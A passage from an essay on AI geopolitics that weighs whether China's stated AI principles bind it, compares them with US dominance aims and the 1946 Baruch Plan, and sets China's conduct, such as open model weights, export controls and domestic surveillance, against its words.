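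A court would probably treat China's statements on AI as policy, not as binding promises. The International Court of Justice treated France's 1974 promise to stop atmospheric nuclear tests as binding, and France had said what it would stop and when. The UN's International Law Commission later explained that a public declaration binds a state only if it is clear and specific. China's statements are general principles addressed to the whole world. If China wanted to be bound, it could declare that it will not disable another country's AI systems without a mandate from the Security Council. The United States could make the same promise, but neither country has done so.

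Even without legal force, the principles give outsiders an argument that Chinese officials can't dismiss as Western. The schoolteacher in Lagos can object to the plan by quoting Xi, without relying on Rawls or Christiano. An official in Beijing who opposed the plan could quote him too, but at greater risk.

An argument from China's own principles can show that China is inconsistent, but not that the principles are right, and China could become consistent again by abandoning them. Applied strictly, the principles would also protect a reckless developer. If every country may develop AI and none may interfere with another, nobody may stop a laboratory whose own government approves of it. Unanimous decisions in WAICO wouldn't solve this, because any member could block a useful step. The principles rule out the test case but offer no other way to end a dangerous race.

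The opposite is true of the American government's published aims. In the AI Action Plan, Trump called it imperative for the United States to hold "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". A president who stopped every rival would be pursuing that aim to its end, so nobody could accuse him of breaking his word. This doesn't help the schoolteacher, because being candid about a plan doesn't give anyone the right to carry it out.

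### An offer that a rival refuses

If China keeps proposing rules and the United States keeps refusing them, Chinese officials could argue that they sought everyone's agreement, that one government prevented it, and that somebody had to act. Would the refusal give China a better claim to lead?

Making serious offers to other governments would give China a better claim to lead those that accepted. If 38 governments, or 138, agree to a rule and China does most of the work of running it, they have reason to follow its lead on matters the rule covers. A government that had made serious offers would also be better placed to plead necessity than one that had made none.

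The offer has to address the danger, however. China has invited the United States to join WAICO, a body for technical standards, open-source software and training in poorer countries. WAICO wouldn't stop a race toward catastrophe, so an American refusal to join isn't a refusal to stop one. A mutual limit on training the most powerful AI systems, with inspectors in both countries, would address the danger more directly. If Beijing proposed that and opened its own laboratories first, Washington's refusal would be much harder to defend.

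The United States once made an offer that did address the danger. In June 1946, when only it had atomic bombs, its delegate Bernard Baruch proposed that an international authority control dangerous nuclear activities everywhere. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls worked, and no country could veto punishment for violations. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to disarm first and objected to losing its veto. That December the UN's Atomic Energy Commission endorsed the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan was never adopted.

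Some people in the West then suggested threatening or attacking the Soviet Union before it could build a bomb. Their argument was serious, because Washington had offered terms and most of the commission had accepted them. But the American offer was partly self-interested, because it would have left the United States as the only country that knew how to make a bomb while the controls were being tested. The Soviet refusal may have been unwise, but it didn't give Washington the right to decide what Russians could build. A Chinese leadership whose proposals Trump had turned down would have an even weaker case, because it would also be stopping laboratories in countries that hadn't refused any offer.

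### Words and conduct

China's conduct partly matches its principles. Companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba have published the weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned) of many of their models, so anyone with enough computing power can run and adapt them. Once someone abroad downloads a model, nobody in Beijing can take it back. The companies have commercial motives, since free models attract users and undercut American competitors, but publishing the weights spreads access to AI instead of monopolizing it. In November 2024, Xi and President Biden also agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

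In other areas the government's conduct has been less consistent. In September 2024 about sixty countries, including the United States, endorsed a blueprint in Seoul for the responsible military use of AI, but China did not. Five months later, in Paris, China signed a declaration on inclusive AI that the United States refused to sign. In October 2025 China announced that foreign companies would need its permission to export many products containing even traces of Chinese rare earths, metals that chipmakers and other manufacturers need. It suspended these rules within weeks, after Trump and Xi met. The rules were an example of the unilateral coercive measures and disruption of AI supply chains that Xi's government had spent two years condemning, though China could call them retaliation, since American chip controls also reach into third countries.

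The contrast is greater inside China, where the WAICO agreement's term "people-centered" evidently doesn't mean that the people affected can object. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to uphold "core socialist values" and prevent their systems from producing anything that might incite subversion. In Xinjiang, the police used a data system that combined information from checkpoints, cameras and personal records. Human Rights Watch examined its mobile app in 2019 and found that it flagged people for ordinary conduct such as using too much electricity.

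This matters to foreigners because China exports some of the technology. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao, Yang and Yuchtman, 2023) found that autocracies and weak democracies are more likely than other countries to import facial-recognition AI from China, especially in years of domestic unrest. They showed no such preference for American AI. The pattern could reflect price, or the refusal of some Western companies to sell. The buyers were governments, and many of their citizens would not have called the purchase a shared benefit. An organization of governments can have the consent of every member without having the consent of those citizens.

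To gauge whether Beijing means what it says about monopolies, foreign officials could watch whether its companies keep publishing their best models for free. A leadership preparing to keep advanced AI for itself would have a strong reason to stop them, and outsiders would notice within months.
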